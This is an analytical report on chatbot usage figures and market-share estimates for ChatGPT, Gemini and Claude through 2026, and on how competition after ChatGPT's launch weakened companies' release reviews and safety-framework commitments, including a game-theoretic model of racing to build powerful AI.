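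| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | over 1 billion |

The two columns are not directly comparable because Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users. But every weekly user is also a monthly user, so by OpenAI's figures ChatGPT had at least 1.2 billion monthly users by late September. Its lead over Gemini was at least about a fifth, and larger if many people use ChatGPT less than once a week.

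Google's estimates from March 2025, which became public during the search remedies trial, compare Gemini and ChatGPT on the same basis. They put Gemini at 350 million monthly users and 35 million daily users, and ChatGPT at 600 million monthly and 160 million daily. On a typical day, then, about 10% of Gemini's monthly users opened it, compared with 27% of ChatGPT's.

Both services grew quickly after releasing image tools. OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and people flooded social media with pictures of themselves in the style of Japanese animated films. Google released a popular image editor that August, and Gemini gained about 200 million monthly users between July and October.

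### How far to trust the counts

OpenAI's count includes some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote on the counting method in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone with separate work and home accounts counted twice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many duplicates are in the 1.2 billion figure, or whether the company still counts this way.

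Google's figure is also hard to check. Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every service, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, while Google announced 900 million.

The June 2026 reports that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users also relied on Sensor Tower, whose figure was an estimate for the app in May, according to ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. OpenAI announced on 31 July that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI has given dates ranging from July to mid-August for when ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users. The milestone came about seven months later than OpenAI had first planned, according to Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026), which cites The Information.

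Growth then sped up sharply. ChatGPT had taken about five months to go from 900 million weekly users to a billion, but OpenAI announced 1.2 billion on 29 September (ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026)). Adam Fry, who leads its consumer products, gave the same figure in November (新浪网's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026)). OpenAI called the September figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users", so it may include other products. But outside estimates of visits to ChatGPT also began to rise in July, after a flat year, so at least some of the growth was real.

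### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Google's management had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Altman's memo as saying, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." In a memo the week before, he had told staff to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's recovery.

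Altman had reasons to worry besides Gemini 3's test results. Gemini had just reached 650 million monthly users, and its share of app downloads rose in late November (Muppidi, *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*). Visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November and again in December, when they dropped 5.6% while visits to Gemini's rose 28% (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was also about to miss its target of a billion weekly users.

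Altman asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, played down the alarm. He called the "code red" "a way of forcing company focus" and said OpenAI was doing "a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*).

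Advertising was the most costly project to postpone, because it was OpenAI's main plan for earning money from people who don't subscribe. But ads would also have given those people a reason to try Gemini, which Google could afford to run without ads because its search business covered the expense.

The memo promised a new reasoning model within about a week, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a better image tool five days later. OpenAI must have been working on both long before the memo, so the code red could have changed little besides their release dates. Altman told CNBC in December that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's numbers less than he had feared and that he expected the code red to end by January. Visits to ChatGPT's website recovered that month. The advertising pilot began on 9 February 2026, according to Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), so the delay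 lasted ten weeks at most.

The code red had no obvious effect on ChatGPT's position. The service had nearly 900 million weekly users when Altman wrote the memo and only slightly more at the end of February. Sensor Tower's measure of its share of assistant users fell from 52.8% in December to 46.4% at the end of May, according to Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI might have done worse without the extra work, but fast growth did not return until the summer.

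### Four estimates of ChatGPT's share

Four research firms published estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026, and the highest is almost twice the lowest.

| Firm and month | What it counts | Where | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, May | People using each assistant by app or web | World | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Comscore, June | Prompts sent by a panel of users | United States | 50% | 30% | 11% |
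| Similarweb, October | Visits to websites | World | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Graphite, September | Website visits and app sessions | World | 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

The differences come mostly from what each firm counts, and multihoming affects the first estimate most. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT, giving it a 100% share, and then 50 of them start using Gemini as well. Adding up the users of each service now gives 150, so ChatGPT's share falls to 67%, although nobody has left it. If those 50 people send half of their questions to Gemini, ChatGPT's share of all questions falls to 75%. Its reach, the proportion of chatbot users who use it, is still 100%.

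Sensor Tower (2026) says it counts unique users across app and web, so a person who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts once for ChatGPT. It does not say how it counts a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini, but to calculate shares it evidently divides every service's users by the same number, about 2.4 billion. American Bazaar reports 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, and dividing each figure by that service's share gives 2.37, 2.39 and 2.38 billion.

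That number could be the sum of every service's users, as in the example, or a count of distinct people. If it were distinct people, the shares of all the services would add up to more than 100%, because anyone who used two would count towards both. Sensor Tower has published only three shares, which add up to 84.4%, and says that every other service is below 5%, so the total can't be calculated. But a "market share" normally means a part of a whole, so Sensor Tower probably added up each service's users.

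Comscore (2026) counted 44.4 million people who used at least one major chatbot on American desktop computers in March 2026. Visitors to the seven services on its list add up to 54.6 million. ChatGPT had 33.9 million visitors, which is 62% of the summed visitors but 76% of the people who used a chatbot. The difference between the totals means that at most 10.2 million people, or 23%, used more than one service. According to Fortune, the app research firm Apptopia found that about one in five users of AI apps had several.

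These counts also show that multihoming only partly explains ChatGPT's falling share. About 10.5 million Americans used a chatbot on a desktop that month without using ChatGPT there. Some may have used it on their phones, but many probably used only rival chatbots. If the same overlap held worldwide, Sensor Tower's 2.4 billion would represent about 1.9 billion people, and ChatGPT would have reached 57% of them.

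Comscore's prompt shares come from people who let the firm track what they do online. *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) puts this panel at between 500,000 and a million people. ChatGPT's share of their prompts fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. ChatGPT would still have received as many prompts in June as in January if the total grew by at least 40%. That is possible, because overall use was growing fast. ChatGPT's American audience across devices reached 99 million in June, up from 59 million a year earlier, according to Keys (2026), in *Comscore*.

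Measuring market share by prompts also favours services where people have longer conversations. Comscore found that the average Copilot conversation in March had 7.1 prompts, compared with 4.9 for ChatGPT and 4.6 for Gemini, so the average Copilot conversation counts for about 45% more than the average ChatGPT one.

Similarweb's shares leave out mobile apps, which account for an estimated 83% of AI use worldwide, according to Graphite's *Five Percent*. This particularly affects Gemini because Google builds it into Android. Of the people who used Gemini on a phone in December 2025, 87.4% had an Android device, according to Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026).

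Similarweb is still useful for following one measure over time. ChatGPT's share of visits was at its lowest in May, at 52.7%, when Gemini's was about 27.8%. By October ChatGPT had gained three points and Gemini had lost 3.6, mostly by August. Google began limiting free users to its lightest model on 9 October, so that change can't have started Gemini's decline. Claude, which PPC Land reports at 8.9% in late May, gained 2.6 points from May to October.

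Graphite, a marketing firm, combined Similarweb's website and app data for six chatbots and counted 76 billion sessions in September, of which ChatGPT had 61.35 billion, or about 81% (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)). This is compatible with Similarweb's 55.7%, which covers only websites. If apps account for 83% of sessions and ChatGPT has 56% of the rest, it would need about 86% of app sessions to reach 81% overall.

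A share that high for apps implies that people hardly use Gemini. Less than 10% of 76 billion sessions, spread over a billion monthly users, is fewer than eight sessions per person per month, while ChatGPT had about 51 for each weekly user. Sensor Tower's figures show a much smaller gap. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 100 for Gemini and 120 for Claude. For Graphite and Sensor Tower both to be right, a Gemini session would have to last more than twice as long as a ChatGPT session. More likely, Graphite misses some of Gemini's use on Android, where people can use it over whatever is on the screen without opening its app. Graphite also leaves out Meta AI and Copilot.

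Multiplying Sensor Tower's user counts by minutes per user gives a better idea of how people divide their time. Among the three leading services, ChatGPT has 55% of the users but 71% of the minutes, while Gemini has 20% of the minutes and Claude has 9%. This estimate is rough because it leaves out every other service, but it shows why ChatGPT can have less than half of all users by one count and most of the activity by another.

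None of the four firms counts AI Mode, which has more than a billion monthly users, or AI Overviews, the written summaries on Google's results page. Adding AI Mode to Sensor Tower's total as one more assistant would cut ChatGPT's share from 46% to about 33%. Whether to include it depends on the question, because someone who types a query into Google's search box and gets a conversation has used a Google chatbot but may never have chosen one. Comscore found AI Overviews on 39.4% of Google desktop searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025.

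ChatGPT has moved into search as well. Fry said in November that the number of questions that make ChatGPT look something up on the web is about 20% of the number of Google searches (ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026)). This is OpenAI's own definition of a search, and it probably inflates the figure because the software decides when to search. Graphite estimated that combined use of search engines and chatbots for search grew by 26% worldwide in 2025, with no fall in the use of Google. Most of ChatGPT's searches so far therefore appear to be additional to Google's.

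### What keeps people using a chatbot

Most ChatGPT users could leave within a minute. OpenAI said in December 2026 that more than 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The other 90% or so have no contract and can use a rival for free.

Habit is probably the strongest reason users stay with ChatGPT, as Allcott and colleagues' experiment with search engines would suggest. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that people who joined in earlier years were sending more messages by mid-2025 than before. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reports that many consumers have settled into routines with a preferred chatbot.

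The habit may have weakened since then. Graphite's count of ChatGPT sessions was flat from July 2025 to June 2026, while OpenAI's count of weekly users rose from 700 million to more than 900 million. If both counts are right, sessions per user fell by more than a fifth. New users may use ChatGPT less often than earlier ones did, or existing users may be taking some of their questions elsewhere, as in the multihoming example.

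The name also helps, since many people use "ChatGPT" to mean any AI chatbot. In a YouGov survey in July 2026, 33.7% of Americans who had recently used generative AI preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% Gemini and 8.2% Copilot. ChatGPT had lost 5.9 percentage points since February and Gemini had gained 6.8, according to eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. Far more people use ChatGPT than prefer it, so some of its users are less attached to it than the weekly totals suggest.

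In March 2026 some users left ChatGPT after a political dispute. Anthropic had refused the US Department of War's terms, and OpenAI then made an agreement with the department. In the week of 9 to 15 March, Americans removed the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate, Huang reports, and many of them seem to have moved to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days. ChatGPT then led again every day, but by a smaller margin than before.

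Some of Claude's new users did not stay. Its desktop conversations in the United States rose to nearly 40 million in April, then fell to 22.3 million in June, still about 20 times the previous October's level. Gemini's use also slowed in early summer, so school and university holidays may explain part of Claude's decline. Despite the removals, Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by May.

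Stored memory could make ChatGPT harder to leave over time. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a person's past conversations, so it may already have details that a new chatbot would lack, such as that they are vegetarian, have a child with asthma or prefer short answers. In Lieberman and Montgomery's terms this is a switching cost, one of the advantages that seemed to be missing in 2022. It is probably small for now, because a user can ask ChatGPT to write down these details and paste the answer into another chatbot, as Anthropic encourages people to do with Claude. Moving years of files and half-finished projects is harder.

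A subscription ties people more firmly to a chatbot, because someone who already pays $20 a month has less reason to pay for a second. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users (Search Engine Land), so the number who pay grew by roughly 70% by December. Subscriptions also help a rival that can win them. Claude's revenue per mobile user in the United States rose from under 50 cents in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower. Some Claude subscribers must also have used ChatGPT, perhaps without paying for it.

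Companies have used low prices and free offers mainly to win people who had not yet subscribed to an AI plan. In late 2025 Google offered customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, 18 months of its paid AI plan for free, and OpenAI gave people in India a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT Go plan. Neither company has said how many of these users went on to pay.

### Studies of switching between models

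Economists have studied switching most closely among software developers, whose choices leave a detailed record. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), by Andrey Fradkin of Boston University, uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where a developer can reach models from many companies through one account. OpenRouter publishes how much text each model processes. Developers there can usually switch by changing the model's name in a line of code.

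Fradkin reports that developers take up a new model quickly and that its use settles within weeks. He also finds that some releases mostly bring in new demand while others take it from existing models, and that many applications use several models at the same time. He concludes that models differ enough in quality and in what they suit for a company to keep customers and charge for its product even while rivals improve.

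*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the market, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. It finds that the leading models and companies change often, and that no model dominates every kind of task. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. The study also estimates a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. Revenue hardly changes, so a company can't expect a discount to pay for itself quickly.

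These results probably exaggerate how freely people move between chatbots. Developers choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, and they can run the same task through two models and compare the results. Someone asking for holiday ideas sees one answer and has little reason to look for another. The finding that probably applies best to ordinary chatbot users is that customers can use a second model without leaving the first, which Comscore's desktop figures also show.

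Like developers, business buyers can test models on their own work, and their software can call a different model for each task, as Microsoft's Copilot now does. But like consumers, they often stay with the supplier they have. A new one may need a security review, a contract and staff training. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed suppliers in the past year. Two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and the rest had changed nothing.

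Yet Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo has a financial interest in that result, but Nolan also describes Anthropic as a favourite among businesses, particularly with software engineers. If companies kept their first supplier but gave new work to another, OpenAI could have lost half its share of a growing market while few of its customers left.

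## What the race did to caution about releases, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing the chatbot in private, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo judged that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

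A developer that delays releasing a model has more time to find faults, but it may lose customers, useful feedback and impatient staff. When a rival launches, the losses from further delay seem larger and the risks of release seem more ordinary.

### Why Anthropic held back Claude

Amodei said he wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players always does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. He told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right to wait, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

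In February 2026 he was more definite about what Anthropic had given up by waiting. He said on a podcast quoted by NDTV that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He saw no reason to hold back once another company had launched. Anthropic released Claude to selected customers on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, and opened it to the public that July.

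Delaying Claude's release gained a few months at most, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Claude was ready, and it may have gained less. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before the ChatGPT launch, and that some staff had feared a competitor would go first. If so, the unreleased Claude was already adding to the pressure that Amodei hoped to avoid. The commercial loss is just as hard to measure, because Anthropic, with 50 people, would have struggled to serve as many users as ChatGPT drew when OpenAI itself had to stop new sign-ups.

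On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board by email that he wanted to release a free language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on people's own computers, and to do it before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money, a strategy economists call pre-emption. ChatGPT's release two months later had the opposite effect. Google reassigned whole departments, and investors put far more money into OpenAI's competitors.

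### How Google changed its release review

Before ChatGPT's release, Google was cautious mostly because it feared for its reputation, and its executives kept defending that caution for a few weeks afterwards. At a conference in December 2022, James Manyika, its senior vice president for technology and society, spoke of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

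According to an internal presentation described by The New York Times in January 2023, Google had set up a "Green Lane", a faster route through the reviews in which staff check whether a product is fair and ethical. Product teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not need 99% and that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

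One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said that its answers on scuba diving were likely to cause serious injury or death. In March members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

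Bloomberg drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, so the change in procedure is hard to doubt. That change does not show that Bard was more dangerous than its competitors, and some employees thought it was safer. The old reviews had also been less strict than their reputation suggested. Two employees said ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics and products for children.

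Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the company had kept the review process it set up in 2018 and had carried out hundreds of reviews. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from May 2023, reported that two of Google's AI teams drew up about 20 policy priorities for Bard. One employee called them "reasonably clear and relatively robust", while others found the scoring largely performative and wanted outside experts to examine the model.

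Critics doubted that Google had ever been cautious on principle. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had left to start a rival chatbot company, told the Post that Google had simply been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue. Timnit Gebru made a similar point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). She thought Google had no business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened search. She also thought sidelining the ethics staff would change little because they had never had much power.

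If Google had compared expected harm with expected benefit, ChatGPT's success would have been a legitimate reason to release its own chatbot, since millions of people had found a flawed one useful. But this does not explain why the required fairness score fell. OpenAI's launch did not reduce the bias in Bard's answers, but it meant that Google stood to lose more by waiting until they improved.

The pressure also reached Meta, where employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its own approvals. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe". BlenderBot avoided subjects such as religion, while ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress.

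### Whether Google's leaders regretted waiting

In a February 2023 email, Pichai told staff that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time, according to Fox Business.

After AI Overviews recommended eating glue and rocks in May 2024, Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, told employees that the company should not hold back features "just because there might be occasional problems". She said it should take risks thoughtfully, test extensively and fix the problems it found, Goodwin reports in *Head of Google Search*. Google had held back Meena and LaMDA for faults that were no worse. The company also said that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced a violation of its content policies. That figure doesn't show how often the feature was wrong, because a false answer need not violate a content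 policy.

In late 2025, Pichai and Sergey Brin publicly disagreed about why Google had not released a chatbot sooner. Pichai said at a conference in October that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot within months, and that its 2022 version still had too many problems for people to accept from Google. In December, Brin told an audience at Stanford that Google had messed up by investing too little after publishing the Transformer and by being too scared to show people a chatbot because chatbots say dumb things.

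Brin's criticism is easier to make now that Gemini has a billion monthly users and people have forgotten most of Bard's mistakes. But Pichai's account also has a weakness, because Google had been turning down requests for a release since 2020 and there is no sign in the record that it had set a date for one.

### Limits on publishing research

The race also led Google to restrict what research it published. At a meeting in February 2023, Jeff Dean announced that researchers could publish only after Google had used their work in products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, of which his department had published nearly 500 since 2019. Employees watching the meeting responded with cheerful emoji, and one told the Post that OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game". Some researchers later left because of the restrictions.

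OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also said the company had been wrong to share its research so freely. He cited danger as well as competition, arguing that it makes no sense to give away the methods for building an extremely powerful AI, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research again in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that vetting had become stricter and bureaucracy had increased. The Financial Times also reported a six-month embargo on generative-AI papers that the company considered strategic. That is longer than rivals took to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

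DeepMind may have lost staff because of its secrecy. According to Fortune (2026), the data firm Zeki found that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with roughly 12 before. A quarter of those who left in the previous year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publishing rules had weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing is consistent with this, but also with other explanations, including competitors' very large pay offers.

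When a company publishes fewer papers, outsiders also find it harder to judge how cautious it is. Some Google employees feared that managers could use the new approvals to suppress awkward findings, such as Gebru's work on the harms of large language models.

### OpenAI and "acceleration risk"

OpenAI also worried about racing. The safety document attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition lowers safety standards, spreads bad habits and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI said that, partly because of this risk, it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. It said it also had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers.

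OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the timing, publicity and pricing of the launch would affect acceleration. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would reduce it. OpenAI added that it had found quiet launches to be of limited use when anyone could easily try the new capability, as had been the case with ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not delay GPT-4 by the six months the forecasters advised. That would have moved its release to September 2023, after Google had replaced Bard's model with PaLM 2. The public also waited less than eight months for GPT-4, because Bing Chat had been running on it since 7 February. The forecasters' advice shows that OpenAI knew delay could slow the race, had a rough figure for how much delay would help, and chose to launch anyway.

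*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares OpenAI's choices with Anthropic's. It argues that a company or government can convince others that it means what it says about AI by sending a costly signal, which is an action or promise that will cost the sender something if it fails to follow through. The sender can tie its hands with a public promise, sink costs at the start (in testing facilities, for instance), accept costs that it will pay later, which CSET calls installment costs, or pay costs at once that it may win back.

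CSET judged that GPT-4's safety document had worked poorly as a signal. Researchers welcomed it, but the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had already shaped opinions of OpenAI's caution. CSET found Anthropic's delay a convincing example of installment costs, because by giving up future revenue the company showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to spur.

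Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was on OpenAI's board. Altman objected to the comparison, and the disagreement became part of the quarrel that led the board to dismiss him in November 2023. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

CSET's praise for Anthropic's delay of Claude relies partly on hindsight. A sacrifice signals sincerity only if the company expects to lose something by it. In the autumn of 2022 even OpenAI's staff mostly guessed that ChatGPT would attract no more than 50,000 users, so Anthropic probably did not know that it was giving up billions. The public had also never heard of Claude, so the delay could not reassure them. Amodei's decision is still evidence of his intentions, but it reached rivals as a signal only after the race had begun.

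### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can erode caution when several teams are racing to build the first extremely powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

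A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and as good as winning when e = 0. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when se/μ = 1/n, so the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety.

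Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1. Each chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

In the next case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the other's. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it loses little by taking extra risk. The equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), or x/2 here. The stronger team wins, and the stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3. Its safety therefore averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67%.

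If everyone's capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. If the leader's safety is s, the second team has to lower its own safety to s − Δ or less to win, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety only until these two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. Two random teams are 1/3 apart on average, so the leader's average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

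The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has as much chance of winning as anyone, so it bears its share of any risk it takes. A weak team that knows it is weak loses that restraint, and a leader who can see a close rival has to cut precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. They also found that higher enmity always makes disaster more likely, while a higher μ, which means skill matters more than risk-taking, makes it less likely.

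Several parts of this model resemble what happened after ChatGPT. Google reduced its fairness requirement when it saw a rival ahead, and the rumours about Claude inside OpenAI are a small example of how information about a competitor can speed up a launch. Developers can now see each other's capabilities on public rankings within days of a release, and in November 2026 the top three companies were days or weeks apart. In the model, the leader is least cautious when gaps are small and information is public.

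### Where chatbots break the assumptions

The teams in the model run a single race, and at e = 1 the losers get nothing, but second place in chatbots was worth a great deal. Gemini reached a billion monthly users even though Google launched second. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, while OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. Anthropic, which had waited, was earning more than OpenAI, which launched first, mostly by selling to businesses and programmers. Amodei believes the delay lost Anthropic the general public, but it may not have lost the company the race.

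A realistic e for chatbots is therefore well below 1, which gives a developer more room to be careful than executives seemed to believe in the winter of 2022. Google could have released Bard several months later and still had its search business, its data centres and, eventually, its billion users. That argument is easier to make in 2026 than it was in 2022, when nobody could rule out that users would settle on ChatGPT permanently.

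Companies also release many versions of a chatbot rather than one, and the failures have so far harmed mainly users and the company responsible. After Bard's error about the telescope, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value and OpenAI lost nothing. A company that bears the losses from its own mistakes has a reason for caution that the model leaves out, because in the model a disaster harms every team equally.

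Precautions don't always slow a product down. Fine-tuning on human ratings made LaMDA both safer and more sensible, and training on human feedback did much to make ChatGPT popular. The trade-off in the model applies better to reviews and tests, which take time and may end in a decision not to release.

Armstrong and colleagues' model may still apply to the case it was meant for, an AI so powerful that building it first would decide the race. If AI systems become good enough to do much of the work of designing their successors, an early lead could grow instead of shrinking, and second place might be worth much less than it was to Google. Recent arguments about slowing down mostly concern that possibility.

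### Safeguards that depend on rivals

From 2023 the leading developers wrote safety frameworks, documents that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first. Amodei hoped competitors would copy it in a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

The frameworks soon included exceptions for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the danger. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did. Anthropic included a similar note in its policy,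 reasoning that if a competitor was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic's contribution would be small.

That reasoning has some force, because withholding a dangerous capability protects nobody if it is freely available elsewhere. But every developer can apply the same argument to the others, so each can regard its own contribution to the risk as small while the total risk grows. The clauses also permit a company to lower its safeguards when a rival does, without requiring it to raise them when a rival does better.

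Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping its "veneer of safety" and had always given too little attention to everyday harms. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic had the binding commitment when it was worth $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion. The article admits that this is a coincidence of dates, but Anthropic did drop the promise just as keeping it became more expensive.

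The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, concluded that all the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The index still credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, but urged the company to reverse the changes in version 3.0.

Six weeks after rewriting its policy, Anthropic published a 244-page document about Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and announced that it would not release the model to the public because it was so skilled at hacking. This was Anthropic's most cautious release decision since 2022. *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New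 Normal* (2026) cites a TIME article that describes OpenAI restricting a model in the same way. Release practice therefore became stricter, at least for hacking and biology, even though the written commitment had weakened. Selling to a few dozen approved customers also costs a company much less than keeping a model to itself, which makes this kind of caution easier to sustain in a race.

### The model OpenAI did not release

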